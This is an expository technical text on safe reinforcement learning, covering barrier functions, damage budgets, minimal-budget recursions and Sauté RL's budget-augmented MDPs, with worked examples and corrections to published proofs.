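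If every policy ends the run soon enough, free loops cannot occur. Feinberg and Huang (2017), in *Reduction of total-cost and average-cost MDPs with weakly continuous transition probabilities*, convert such problems into discounted ones. In the simplest case, the expected remaining length of the run is at most $H$ steps from every state under every stationary policy. This condition is demanding because it applies to bad policies as well as good ones. The transformation divides the costs in each state by a bound on the expected remaining length and adjusts the transition probabilities to match. The discount factor can then be any value from $1-1/H$ up to, but not including, 1, so a limit of 100 expected steps allows a discount factor as low as 0.99. Feinberg and Huang also assume compact action sets that vary continuously with the state, which excludes the runaway actions described above.

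*Convergence of Value Functions for Finite Horizon Markov Decision Processes with Constraints* (Ichihara, 2021) studies the case where long runs can be profitable. The model has countably many states, and the run stops when it enters a given absorbing set. The agent maximises reward, so a forbidden outcome has a value of minus infinity rather than plus infinity. For example, a final reward of minus infinity in some states means the agent must avoid being there at the end of the horizon. The agent controls the transition probabilities directly, with a penalty that grows as they move further from their default values.

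The behaviour of the finite-horizon values depends on a critical number $\lambda_*$, which is roughly the best long-run net reward per step that the agent can earn without being absorbed. If $\lambda_*<0$, the values converge to a solution of the stationary equation, the counterpart of the Bellman equation. If $\lambda_*>0$, they converge only after a normalisation that removes their growth. If $\lambda_*=0$, they go to infinity, but no faster than logarithmically.

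All three cases already occur with one state outside the absorbing set. Suppose that by default the run stops with probability one half at each step, that the agent earns $r$ per step, and that stopping is worth nothing. In Ichihara's model with the simplest cost parameter, forcing the run to continue costs $\log 2$ per step, so $\lambda_*=r-\log 2$. The finite-horizon values satisfy

$$v_n=r+\log\big(\tfrac12 e^{v_{n-1}}+\tfrac12\big),\qquad v_0=0.$$

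For $r=\log 1.5$, the finite-horizon values converge to $\log 3\approx 1.10$. For $r=\log 2$, they are exactly $\log(n+1)$, which grows without limit but so slowly that doubling the horizon adds less than 0.7. For $r=\log 3$, they eventually rise by about 0.41 at each step. Near the critical value, finite-horizon calculations can be misleading because the values may seem to have settled when they are still growing without limit.

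## Barrier functions and damage budgets (2020–2022)

Trimming finds the feasible states of a finite model only if we know which transitions are possible. An agent that learns by trial and error doesn't know this at first, and may discover that an action is dangerous only by taking it. Between 2020 and 2022, Agustin Castellano, Juan Bazerque and Enrique Mallada, joined in 2021 by Hancheng Min, studied how such an agent can learn which actions are safe and how much harm it does in the process. Their safety cost is 0 or 1 at each step, and they call a cost of 1 *damage*. The agent observes damage separately from the reward it tries to maximise.

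### A barrier of zero or minus infinity

Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Assured RL*, begin with the case in which no damage is acceptable. They add a barrier term to the reward, which is 0 for a step without damage and minus infinity for a step with damage. If $D_{t+1}$ is the damage done at step $t$, this term equals $\log(1-D_{t+1})$. The barrier function of a policy $\pi$ is the expected sum of these terms when the agent starts with action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$:

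$$B^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\log(1-D_{t+1})\;\Big|\;s_0=s,\,a_0=a\Big].$$

A policy's barrier function is 0 if damage has probability zero and minus infinity otherwise. The optimal barrier function $B^*$ is the maximum over all policies. It is 0 if some policy avoids damage forever with probability one after the agent takes $a$ in $s$, and minus infinity otherwise.

To derive the Bellman equation, we separate the first step from the rest. The first step contributes $\log(1-D_{t+1})$ and leads to some state $s'$, where the best continuation is worth $\max_{a'}B^*(s',a')$. Therefore

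$$B^*(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\log(1-D_{t+1})+\max_{a'}B^*(s',a')\Big].$$

The equation means that a pair $(s,a)$ is safe exactly when it cannot cause damage immediately and every possible next state has at least one safe action. Trimming keeps an action under the same condition.

An infinite penalty leaves the expectation undefined when damage has probability zero, because zero times infinity has no definite value. Castellano and colleagues instead use a finite penalty $\lambda$, compute the expectation, and only then let $\lambda$ grow to infinity, so that damage with probability zero contributes nothing. They take this limit for one policy at a time, so it does not imply that a large finite penalty leads to the same optimal policy as an infinite one.

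The action value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected discounted reward plus the barrier terms. If rewards are bounded, the discounted reward $G^{\pi}(s,a)$ is finite, and so

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=G^{\pi}(s,a)+B^{\pi}(s,a).$$

Castellano and colleagues write their theorem as $Q^{\pi}=Q^{\pi}+B^{\pi}$. The same function can appear on both sides because adding minus infinity a second time changes nothing. A learning algorithm can therefore set an action value to minus infinity as soon as the barrier is minus infinity. Since $B^{\pi}$ doesn't depend on rewards, an agent can also learn the barrier once and use it for several tasks.

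The split holds for each policy, but we can't optimise the two parts separately and add the results. Suppose there is no discounting, and a harmless first step leads to a state with a dangerous action worth 10 and a safe action worth 1. The barrier of the first step is 0 and the best unconstrained return is 10, so the sum is 10, but the best safe return is 1. The agent has to maximise its return over safe actions only.

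### Learning the barrier

Learning whether a probability is zero is much easier than learning its size. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* illustrates this with slot machines that sometimes cause damage. An agent that tolerates no damage can drop a machine the first time it causes any. It will never drop a safe machine, and it will take ten plays on average to drop one that causes damage 10% of the time.

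If the agent tolerates failure rates of up to 10%, a single failure is weak evidence against a machine. The agent then needs a statistical test that drops a machine once the observed failures are sufficiently more likely under a high failure rate than under a low one. Suppose the two rates are 10% and 5%, and the agent accepts a 5% risk of dropping a machine at the lower rate. The theory of such tests implies that dropping a machine right at the 10% limit takes at least 145 plays on average. The strict requirement is therefore easier to learn.

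In an MDP, an action can also be unsafe because of what happens later. The barrier learner handles this as follows:

1. Set $B(s,a)=0$ for all state-action pairs.
2. Draw a pair at random from those with $B(s,a)=0$, and observe the next state $s'$ and the damage $d$.
3. Add $\log(1-d)+\max_{a'}B(s',a')$ to $B(s,a)$.
4. Go back to step 2.

Step 3 changes $B(s,a)$ only if damage occurred or the learner has already marked every action in $s'$ as unsafe. In either case, the value becomes minus infinity and stays there. The learner never marks a safe pair as unsafe, because a safe pair never causes damage and always leads to a state with a safe action, which the learner has not marked either. Its only possible error is failing to mark an unsafe pair.

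The learner identifies unsafe actions one step at a time, working backwards from the damage. For example, a door may be harmless itself but lead into a room with two actions, each of which causes damage with probability 0.1. The learner cannot mark the door as unsafe until both actions in the room have caused damage, which takes ten tries of each on average. After that, it marks the door the next time it tries it.

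*Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* gives a bound on the expected number of draws $T$ until the learner has marked every unsafe pair:

$$\mathbb{E}[T]\le (L+1)\,\frac{|S||A|}{\rho}\,\log(|S||A|+1).$$

Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $\rho$ is a lower bound on the positive transition probabilities, and the lag $L$ is the largest number of steps that may pass before damage from an unsafe action can appear. With 100 states, 4 actions, $\rho=0.01$ and $L=3$, the bound is about 960,000 draws.

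The proof needs two corrections. It uses $\log(n+1)$ as an upper bound for the sum $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1n$, but the sum is slightly larger. Replacing the logarithm with $1+\log(|S||A|)$ fixes this and raises the number of draws in the example to 1.1 million. The more important correction is to $\rho$, which the theorem uses as a lower bound only on the probabilities of next states. If an action always leads to the same state but causes damage once in a thousand tries, $\rho$ can be 1 even though the learner needs a thousand tries on average to observe the damage. So $\rho$ must also be a lower bound on the probability of damage.

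Exposure is the number of times the learner takes an unsafe pair, whether or not damage follows. It also cannot exceed $T$, because no unsafe pairs remain after $T$ draws. The actual damage is much smaller, because the learner never again draws a pair that has caused damage. Total damage is therefore at most one unit per state-action pair, or 400 units in the example, however long the learner learns. Some damage is unavoidable, because damage is the learner's only evidence that an action is unsafe.

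However, this learner can start from any state, as in a simulator. An agent that moves through the world might arrive in a state where it has marked every action. The 2020 algorithm then ends the episode early and treats the state as if damage had occurred. This works in training if someone can pick up the robot. A deployed agent cannot have this option, because a harmless way to stop would itself be a safe action.

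### Results in a maze and with a robot

To also maximise reward, Castellano and colleagues combine the barrier with Q-learning. This standard algorithm keeps a table of action values and moves each entry towards the observed reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Q-learning sometimes takes a random action to explore, but their "assured" version explores only among actions it has not marked as unsafe.

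In the first experiment, Castellano and colleagues trained 1,000 agents of each kind to find their way through a small maze. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 10, and bumping into a wall counted as damage. The shortest route led through a corridor in which two of the four actions hit a wall. Both kinds of agent took a similar time to learn to reach the goal. The assured agents eventually stopped hitting walls, while the standard agents kept hitting them throughout training.

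The standard agents also received a reward of minus infinity for hitting a wall, so a single collision recorded the danger in their tables. They kept colliding because 10% of their actions were exploratory and chosen without regard to the table. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of excluding known dangers from exploration. A standard agent with this one change would also avoid repeating collisions.

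In the 2021 experiment, a robot moved at 0.5 metres per second in a square with sides of length 5 and an obstacle in the middle, choosing a new heading every half second. Castellano and colleagues divided its position and heading into $21\times21\times8=3{,}528$ states and gave it 8 actions. The robot first learned the barrier in two million episodes of up to 100 steps each, starting from random positions and choosing randomly among actions presumed safe. It then learned to drive to a goal on the other side, with a penalty of 100 for crashing and a bonus of 100 for arriving.

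After this preparation, the assured robot reached the goal in all 100 test runs at every stage of training tested. A standard Q-learning robot reached it in 49 of 100 runs after 20,000 episodes and again after 50,000. The assured robot was also usually faster and kept farther from the obstacle.

These results show that a known barrier makes the task easier to learn, but not that learning the barrier first saves effort overall, because learning it took forty times as many episodes as the longer of these two training periods. The tests also can't establish safety with probability one. If the runs are independent, a robot that crashes 3% of the time still has about a 5% chance of completing 100 runs without a crash. The theory doesn't establish it either, since it covers a finite MDP and the robot moves continuously. The same action may have different outcomes at two positions in the same grid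 cell, but one crash marks the action for the whole cell. This is probably why the robot stays so far from the obstacle.

### From zero damage to a damage budget

In some problems, up to $\Delta$ units of damage are acceptable in each run. In 2022, Castellano and colleagues reduced this case to the zero-damage case by adding the remaining budget $z$ to the state. The augmented MDP has $\Delta+1$ copies of the original state space, one for each value of $z$ from 0 to $\Delta$. A step without damage stays in the same copy, and a step with damage moves to the copy for $z-1$. Damage at $z=0$ is a violation, so this is a zero-damage problem on a larger set of states.

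The proof that both problems are equivalent compares their histories. From the sequence of damages we can compute every remaining budget, and from the budgets we can recover the damages:

$$z_t=\Delta-\sum_{k=1}^{t}D_k,\qquad D_{t+1}=z_t-z_{t+1}.$$

Each history of the original MDP thus corresponds to exactly one history of the augmented MDP. Given a policy for one problem, we obtain a policy for the other by choosing actions with the same probabilities after corresponding histories. Corresponding histories are then equally likely, because their initial probabilities are equal and each step multiplies both by the same action probability and the same transition probability. Both policies therefore have the same expected reward and the same probability of exceeding the budget.

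The agent needs no memory beyond $z$. Almost-sure and average constraints are equivalent when the limit is zero, and stationary policies suffice for average constraints. Stationary policies therefore also suffice in the augmented MDP, where they depend only on $s$ and $z$.

### The minimal budget

However, the agent now has to learn a barrier for every value of $z$. With 100 states, 4 actions and $\Delta=50$, the table grows from 400 entries to 20,400. Castellano and colleagues avoid this by observing that an action that is safe with some budget is also safe with any larger budget. The agent therefore only needs to know, for each pair $(s,a)$, the smallest budget with which the action is safe, which they call the minimal budget $k_*(s,a)$. If a stationary policy of the augmented MDP takes only actions with $k_*(s,a)\le z$, it is feasible from every state and budget for which a feasible policy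 exists.

The same 400 numbers apply to every $\Delta$. In the left/right example, the minimal budget is 1 for "left" and 0 for "right", so the agent may go left while some budget remains. However, the saving applies only to safety. The best permitted action may depend on $z$, so the agent still has to learn action values for the augmented states.

The minimal budget satisfies the recursion

$$k_*(s,a)=\max_{s':\,p(s'\mid s,a)>0}\Big[\mathbf{1}_d(s,a,s')+\min_{a'}k_*(s',a')\Big],$$

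where $\mathbf{1}_d(s,a,s')$ is 1 if damage is possible on the transition from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$, and 0 if not. The agent picks the best next action but has to prepare for the worst possible next state, as if an opponent chose the outcome. If its budget is smaller than the right-hand side, some outcome with positive probability leaves it with too little. If its budget is at least as large, it can cope with every outcome.

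The recursion alone doesn't determine $k_*$. Adding 1 to all values raises both sides by 1, so the equation still holds. To find the right solution, we start with zero everywhere and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. After $n$ rounds, the result is the finite-horizon value $k_n$, the most damage that can occur in the next $n$ steps if the agent plays as well as possible. These values never decrease with $n$ or exceed $k_*$.

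Their limit $k_\infty$ is also large enough. Suppose the agent always picks the action with the lowest $k_\infty$. By the recursion, this value never increases during a run and decreases by at least 1 whenever damage occurs. Since it cannot become negative, the total damage is at most its initial value, which is therefore a sufficient budget, and $k_\infty=k_*$. If we start with the constant 1 instead of 0, the values in every round are 1 too high and the procedure converges to $k_*+1$, which assigns a budget of 1 even to a finished run.

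If a pair has an infinite minimal budget, its value rises forever. But for a given $\Delta$ we only need to know whether $k_*$ exceeds $\Delta$, so we can replace any value above $\Delta$ by $\Delta+1$ after each round. This does not affect the values up to $\Delta$, since the recursion uses only maxima, minima and the addition of 0 or 1. Every round except the last raises at least one of the $|S||A|$ values by at least 1, and none can go above $\Delta+1$. The procedure therefore stops after at most $(\Delta+1)|S||A|+1$ rounds.

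The following example has four states, A to D, and a terminal state. The budget is $\Delta=3$, so the cap is 4. The numbered columns show the values after each round.

| State and action | Possible outcomes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | $k_*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, short | B without damage, or C with damage | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A, long | B with damage | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
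| B, push | end with damage | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, slide | D without damage | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | ∞ |
| C, push | B with damage | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| D, spin | end without damage, or D again with damage | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | ∞ |

In round 4, for instance, "short" gets a value of 3, the larger of the budgets needed for its two outcomes. If it leads to B, the agent needs a budget of 1. If it leads to C, the agent needs 1 for the damage it has just suffered and 2 more from there. The sixth round changes nothing, so the procedure stops. Without the cap, the values of "slide" and "spin" would increase by 1 in every round.

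With a budget of 3, the agent may take either action in A. With a budget of 2, it must take "long", even if "short" leads to C only once in a hundred times. In that case, "short" followed by "push" causes 1.02 units of damage on average, while "long" followed by "push" always causes 2. If "spin" causes damage with probability 0.1, the average damage after "slide" is only 0.11 units, but no finite budget is certain to be enough.

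The barrier equation for zero damage also has the problem of multiple solutions, since the function that is minus infinity everywhere satisfies it. *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes all the equation's solutions for deterministic systems with continuous states and finitely many actions. Except for the solution in which everything counts as unsafe, each one corresponds to a region where the agent can stay safe forever but which it cannot enter from outside.

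A table initialized to zero avoids the bad solution. A neural network can still reach it, because training on some states changes the network's output for others. The paper reports that adding examples of states known to be safe helped prevent a collapse to "everything is unsafe". Other researchers make the solution unique by discounting future damage, but this loses accuracy. With a discount factor of 0.99, certain failure 500 steps from now has a value of 0.007, which is hard to distinguish from safety.

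### Only the possible transitions matter

Like the constraint itself, the recursion for $k_*$ depends only on which transitions are possible. An estimated model therefore gives the exact minimal budgets if it has the same possible transitions as the true model, even if its probabilities are far off, such as 0.3 for a true probability of 0.01.

This gives a simple bound on the amount of data. Suppose every combination of next state and damage has a probability of either zero or at least $\mu$. If we sample a pair $(s,a)$ $N$ times, we miss a particular possible outcome with probability at most $(1-\mu)^N\le e^{-\mu N}$. There are at most $2|S|$ outcomes for each of the $|S||A|$ pairs, so the probability of missing any of them is at most $2|S|^2|A|e^{-\mu N}$. It is at most $\delta$ if

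$$N\ge\frac{1}{\mu}\log\frac{2|S|^2|A|}{\delta}.$$

For $\mu=0.01$, 100 states, 4 actions and $\delta=0.05$, the logarithm is $\log 1{,}600{,}000\approx 14.29$, so we need 1,429 samples per pair, or 571,600 in total. Reducing $\delta$ by a factor of 100 requires only 461 more samples per pair, but reducing $\mu$ by a factor of 10 multiplies the sample count by 10.

Castellano and colleagues compare this with the data needed to find a nearly optimal policy, which grows as $1/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ per pair, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted loss of reward. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=1$, this factor is a million, whereas $1/\mu$ is 100 in our example. Learning safety has less of a data advantage if dangerous transitions are very rare, and an agent that must also earn a high reward has to solve both problems.

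The method assumes that we can sample every pair as often as we like. This is reasonable in a simulator, but in the real world sampling can cause a lot of damage. The barrier learner can drop an action after it first causes damage. With a positive budget, the action may still be acceptable, so the learner has to try it 1,429 times to find out where it can lead, even if it causes damage every time.

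### Transitions rarer than μ and runs that never end

In a finite model, some positive transition probability is always the smallest, so a suitable $\mu$ exists, but we have to assume that we know it. This is realistic for a board game with dice, where we can read it off the rules. For a physical system, we often don't know the probability of a rare accident. The discretised robot is also difficult, because an action may lead into another cell only from a tiny corner of the current one.

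If a harmful transition has probability $10^{-5}$, then 1,429 samples will miss it 98.6% of the time. Sampling produces only transitions that can occur, so this kind of error can only omit outcomes from the maximum in the recursion. The estimated minimal budget is then either too low or unaffected. The error can therefore make the agent less cautious but not more, and we cannot detect it from the data.

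Without the assumption, the sample size still ensures with probability $1-\delta$ that every transition we missed has a probability below $\mu$. This guarantee is much weaker, because a transition with probability 0.009 at each step occurs in 60% of runs of 100 steps. Even with the assumption, the policy is guaranteed to be safe with probability one only if learning succeeded, which has a probability of at least 95% in our example.

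Every learning method needs some such information. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that, for safety requirements, no learner can find a nearly optimal policy with high probability using a number of samples that is independent of the transition probabilities. If we give a previously certain transition a very small chance of leading to failure, the learner will most likely see the same data as before, but over an unlimited run that chance recurs until failure is almost certain.

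Like Castellano and colleagues, researchers who verify systems with unknown probabilities often assume a known lower bound on the positive ones. *PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP* (2022) treats this as a fairly light requirement, at least compared with knowing the whole graph of possible transitions. According to *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023), earlier methods for similar problems needed either the bound or the graph. For $k_*$, anyone who knows the graph needs no samples. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) also assumes the bound, but deals with reaching a target rather than avoiding harm. The bound ensures that a learner will probably observe progress towards the target within a finite number of samples.

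The 2022 paper also assumes that every policy eventually reaches an end state. This version has no discounting, so the assumption is what keeps the total reward finite. Taken literally, it excludes even the left/right example, because an agent that always goes left never finishes. This doesn't matter in the example, since going left forever violates any finite budget and every feasible policy ends the run. A weaker condition, covering only feasible policies, would therefore be enough.

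Some condition is necessary, though. If we add a third action, "wait", which earns 1 and causes no damage, the agent can collect an infinite reward within any budget, and comparing total rewards becomes meaningless. The recursion still correctly gives "wait" a minimal budget of 0, because neither the recursion nor its proof requires the run to end. The minimal budget can also be infinite when the run is guaranteed to end. "Spin" in the table ends the run with probability one, but the damage it may cause first is unbounded. The assumption is unnecessary if rewards are discounted, as in the 2021 paper.

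## Moving the constraint into the state and the cost: Sauté RL (2022)

Castellano and colleagues counted damage in whole units, so a damage budget of 5 required only six copies of the original state space. In the same year, Sootla and colleagues extended the idea to safety costs of any size, to continuous states and actions, and to harm that counts less the later it occurs. They called their model a Sauté MDP, short for "safety augmented". It adds the remaining budget to the state and assigns a high cost to violations, without changing the learning algorithm.

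### Deriving the new state variable

With a safety discount factor $\gamma_l$, the constraint is $\sum_t\gamma_l^{t}\,l(s_t,a_t)\le d$. Write $l_t$ for $l(s_t,a_t)$. After step $t$, the unused part of the budget is

$$w_t=d-\sum_{k=0}^{t}\gamma_l^{k}\,l_k,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w_t=w_{t-1}-\gamma_l^{t}\,l_t\quad\text{with } w_{-1}=d.$$

An agent that tracked $w$ would also have to track the time, because one unit of harm at step $t$ uses up only $\gamma_l^t$ units of the budget. Sootla and colleagues remove the time by rescaling. They define $z_t=w_{t-1}/\gamma_l^{t}$, which gives

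$$z_{t+1}=\frac{w_{t-1}-\gamma_l^{t}\,l_t}{\gamma_l^{t+1}}=\frac{z_t-l_t}{\gamma_l},\qquad z_0=d.$$

The next value of $z$ depends only on the current $z$, state and action, so $z$ can be added to the state of an MDP. Rescaling doesn't change the sign, so the earlier condition on the partial sums becomes $z_t\ge0$ at every step.

Take a budget of $d=2$, a discount factor of $\gamma_l=0.9$ and safety costs of 0.5, 1 and 1.

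| Step $t$ | $z_t$ before the step | Safety cost $l_t$ | Unused budget $w_t$ | $z_{t+1}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 1.67 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 1 | −0.21 | −0.29 |

The third cost breaks the constraint, because it brings the discounted total to $0.5+0.9+0.81=2.21$, which is 0.21 over the budget. We can also see this from $z$, the largest safety cost the agent can incur at the current step without going over the budget. Before the third cost, $z$ was 0.74, and the third cost is larger than that.

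With a discount factor of $\gamma_l=0.9$, however, the budget $z$ grows by 11% at each harmless step. After 20 such steps, a budget of 2 has become $2/0.9^{20}\approx 16.5$, and the agent may do that much harm at once. Starting from a budget of 2, it may instead do 0.2 units of harm at every step forever, since $(2-0.2)/0.9=2$ leaves $z$ unchanged. The total undiscounted harm is then infinite. If the budget represents a real limit on accumulated harm, $\gamma_l$ should therefore be 1, which makes the update $z'=z-l$.

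### From the constraint to an infinite cost, and then to a finite one

The second step replaces the task cost with

$$\tilde c_\infty(s,z,a)=\begin{cases}c(s,a)&\text{if } z\ge0,\\+\infty&\text{if } z<0.\end{cases}$$

The agent now minimises the expected discounted sum of $\tilde c_\infty$ without any constraint. This is Bertsekas's device of 1972, with the states in which $z\ge0$ as the allowed region. Since a learning algorithm can't average infinite numbers, Sootla and colleagues then replace infinity with a finite penalty $n$:

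$$\tilde c_n(s,z,a)=\begin{cases}c(s,a)&\text{if } z\ge0,\\n&\text{if } z<0.\end{cases}$$

After a violation, the agent incurs a cost of $n$ at every step instead of the task cost. In the run above, these costs start at step 3 and add up to $\gamma^3 n/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor for the task cost.

The penalty comes one step after the action that caused it. This makes no difference in an infinite run, but most learning algorithms work with finite episodes. If the last action of an episode exceeds the budget, $z$ becomes negative only after the episode is over, so the formula as written never applies the penalty. An implementation therefore has to compute the cost from the new value of $z$ or add a final step.

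In software, the construction is a wrapper around the simulated environment. At every step the wrapper updates $z$, appends it to the observation and replaces the cost if $z$ is negative. Any standard algorithm can then learn in the wrapped environment, and $n$ is the only new parameter to choose. Because the budget $d$ only sets the starting value of $z$, one policy $\pi(a\mid s,z)$ can work for many budgets.

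Sootla and colleagues divide the safety state by the budget, so that it starts at 1 and follows $z'=(z-l/d)/\gamma_l$. The result is guaranteed to lie between zero and one only without safety discounting and before any violation, although they write that it always does. If the budget varies between runs, every run must use the same divisor. Otherwise a value of 0.5 could mean 20 units left in one run and 40 in another, and the same cost would reduce it by different amounts.

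### Earlier uses of a remaining budget

Control theorists had already tracked a dwindling resource in this way. Daryin and Kurzhanski (2005), in *Nonlinear Control Synthesis Under Double Constraints*, studied a linear system in continuous time whose controller has a limit on the control $u$ at each moment and another on its total use, as with a craft that has limited thrust and limited fuel. They added a state $k$ for the resource that is left, with

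$$\dot k(t)=-\|u(t)\|^2_{R(t)},\qquad k(t)\ge0,$$

where the matrix $R(t)$ sets how much each kind of control consumes. Integrating this equation gives back the limit on total use. The controller must steer the system into a target set whatever a bounded disturbance does, so the problem involves no probabilities, and the controller knows the dynamics. It is also easier than a general safety budget in one respect. Only the control consumes the resource, so the controller can stop all consumption by setting $u=0$. A car that is already skidding has no such option.

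The exact update $z'=(z-l)/\gamma_l$ comes from research on risk. Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, minimised the average cost in the worst runs, for example the worst 5%. This quantity is also called the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). For a random cost $X$ and a level $\alpha$, here 0.95, it equals

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X)=\min_{\nu}\Big\{\nu+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(X-\nu,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

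For a fixed $\nu$, the agent minimises the expected amount by which its discounted cost exceeds $\nu$. Bäuerle and Ott show that it needs to remember only the current state and a running threshold, which starts at $\nu$ and changes from $x$ to $(x-c)/\gamma$ after a cost of $c$. If we use the costs in the table as the agent's costs and set $\nu=2$, the threshold ends at −0.29, and multiplying its magnitude by $0.9^3$ gives the excess of 0.21. An outer minimisation chooses the starting value, which isn't given in advance.

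In *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) made the CVaR a constraint on a separate cost and adapted the method to learning. Their augmented state follows the same update and also starts at $\nu$. When the run ends with a value of $x$, the agent incurs a cost of $\lambda\max(-x,0)/(1-\alpha)$, where the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ penalizes exceeding the threshold. The algorithm adjusts $\nu$, $\lambda$ and the policy at different speeds and converges to a locally optimal policy. The starting state and the cost of the augmented problem therefore change while the agent learns, whereas both are fixed from the beginning in a Sauté MDP.

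| Work | What the extra state tracks | Starting value | Effect of falling below zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daryin and Kurzhanski | control resource left | given | ruled out; no control is available |
| Bäuerle and Ott | threshold above which costs matter | chosen by optimisation | all further costs count |
| Chow and colleagues | the same, for a separate constraint cost | adjusted during learning | a final charge in proportion to the excess |
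| Sootla and colleagues | safety budget left | $d$ | infinity, or $n$, at every later step |

A CVaR constraint is stricter than an average constraint but still allows large violations. Suppose 1% of runs cause $3d$ units of harm and all others cause $0.5d$. The worst 5% of runs then average $(0.01\cdot3d+0.04\cdot0.5d)/0.05=d$, which satisfies a CVaR limit of $d$ at level $\alpha=0.95$. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the CVaR approaches the worst-case harm, so the constraint approaches the almost-sure one.

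### Three theorems

Theorem 1 of Sootla and colleagues covers deterministic problems. Let $J$ be the task cost of a policy and $W$ the budget it has left at the end of the run. The theorem concerns three problems: minimising $J$ subject to $W\ge0$, the infinite-cost problem, and the Lagrangian problem

$$\min_\pi\max_{\lambda\ge0}\,\{J-\lambda W\}.$$

An optimal policy for any of them is optimal for all three. To see why, fix a policy and look at the inner maximum. If $W\ge0$, the best choice is $\lambda=0$, which gives $J$. If $W<0$, a larger $\lambda$ is always better and the maximum is infinite. The Lagrangian problem therefore assigns the same cost to each policy as the infinite-cost problem does. (The theorem tacitly assumes that some policy is feasible. Otherwise every policy is optimal for the last two problems and the first has no solution.)

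When transitions are random, the two problems are no longer equivalent. The usual Lagrangian method uses the expected value of $W$, so it assigns an infinite cost only if the policy exceeds the budget on average. The infinite-cost problem assigns an infinite cost to any run that exceeds the budget.

The theorem on random transitions needs three assumptions:

- **A1.** The cost $\tilde c_n$ is bounded, measurable, non-negative and lower semicontinuous in $(s,z,a)$.
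- **A2.** The set of actions is compact.
- **A3.** The transitions of the augmented MDP are weakly continuous. That is, the expected value of any bounded continuous function of the next $(s',z')$ is continuous in $(s,z,a)$.

Under these assumptions, part (a) of Theorem 2 states that for any finite $n$ the optimal value $V_n$ satisfies the Bellman equation

$$V_n(s,z)=\min_a\big\{\tilde c_n(s,z,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_n(s',z')]\big\},$$

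and that some optimal policy depends only on $s$ and $z$. By part (b), $V_n$ rises to the optimal value $V_\infty$ of the infinite-cost problem as $n$ grows. Theorem 3 connects this problem with the original constraint. If the infinite-cost problem has an optimal policy with finite cost, that policy minimises the task cost among all policies that keep $z_t\ge0$ at every step with probability one.

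### Why the infinite-cost problem is equivalent

Let $T$ be the first step at which $z$ is negative, with $T=\infty$ if this never happens. As with Bertsekas's device, a policy that violates the constraint with positive probability has infinite expected cost, because $T=t$ has positive probability for some finite $t$, and step $t$ alone contributes an infinite amount. If a violation has probability zero, $\tilde c_\infty$ equals $c$ at every step with probability one, so the policy has the same finite expected cost in both problems. Therefore, if at least one policy is feasible, both problems have the same optimal policies.

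The printed proof of Theorem 3 explicitly shows only that a policy with finite cost is feasible. It also needs the fact that a feasible policy's modified cost equals its task cost. Without this, the proof doesn't rule out another feasible policy with a lower task cost. When task costs are bounded, every feasible policy meets the theorem's condition of finite cost.

If the starting state is random and there is any positive probability of a start from which no policy is safe, every policy has infinite expected cost. An agent that minimises this average then has no reason to act safely from the other starting states. Minimising the cost separately from each starting state, as in the Bellman equation, avoids this problem.

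### When no policy is feasible

From an infeasible start, the almost-sure problem has no solution, while in the infinite-cost problem every policy is optimal. A policy that fails once in a billion runs ties with one that fails immediately. The penalised problem still distinguishes between them, because the expected cost of a policy is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t<T}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]+\frac{n}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T}\big],$$

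where $\gamma^T$ counts as zero if no violation occurs. For large $n$, the agent mainly tries to make $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^T]$ small, so it prefers violations that are unlikely or late.

Whether this is desirable depends on the application. With $\gamma=0.95$, a certain violation at step 100 contributes $0.95^{100}\approx0.006$ to this expectation, and a 1% chance of an immediate violation contributes 0.01, so the agent would choose the certain violation. Once $z$ is negative, the agent also incurs a cost of $n$ at every step whatever it does, so it has no reason to limit further harm. The final cost in the method of Chow and colleagues grows with the excess, which gives the agent a reason to limit it.

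We can sometimes tell from the optimal value that a start is infeasible. From a feasible start, $V_n$ is at most $c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ for every $n$, because a safe policy never incurs the penalty. If task costs are at most 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, an optimal value above 100 proves that no policy can keep within the budget. A learning algorithm only estimates this value, so an estimate above 100 suggests infeasibility but doesn't prove it.

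### The penalty must be at least as large as the task cost

Sootla and colleagues call their assumptions mild and remark that a continuous, bounded task cost is enough for A1, but this is true only if $n$ is large enough. The cost is $c(s,a)$ at $z=0$ and $n$ for $z$ just below zero, so lower semicontinuity requires $n\ge c(s,a)$. Any penalty $n\ge c_{\max}$ is sufficient.

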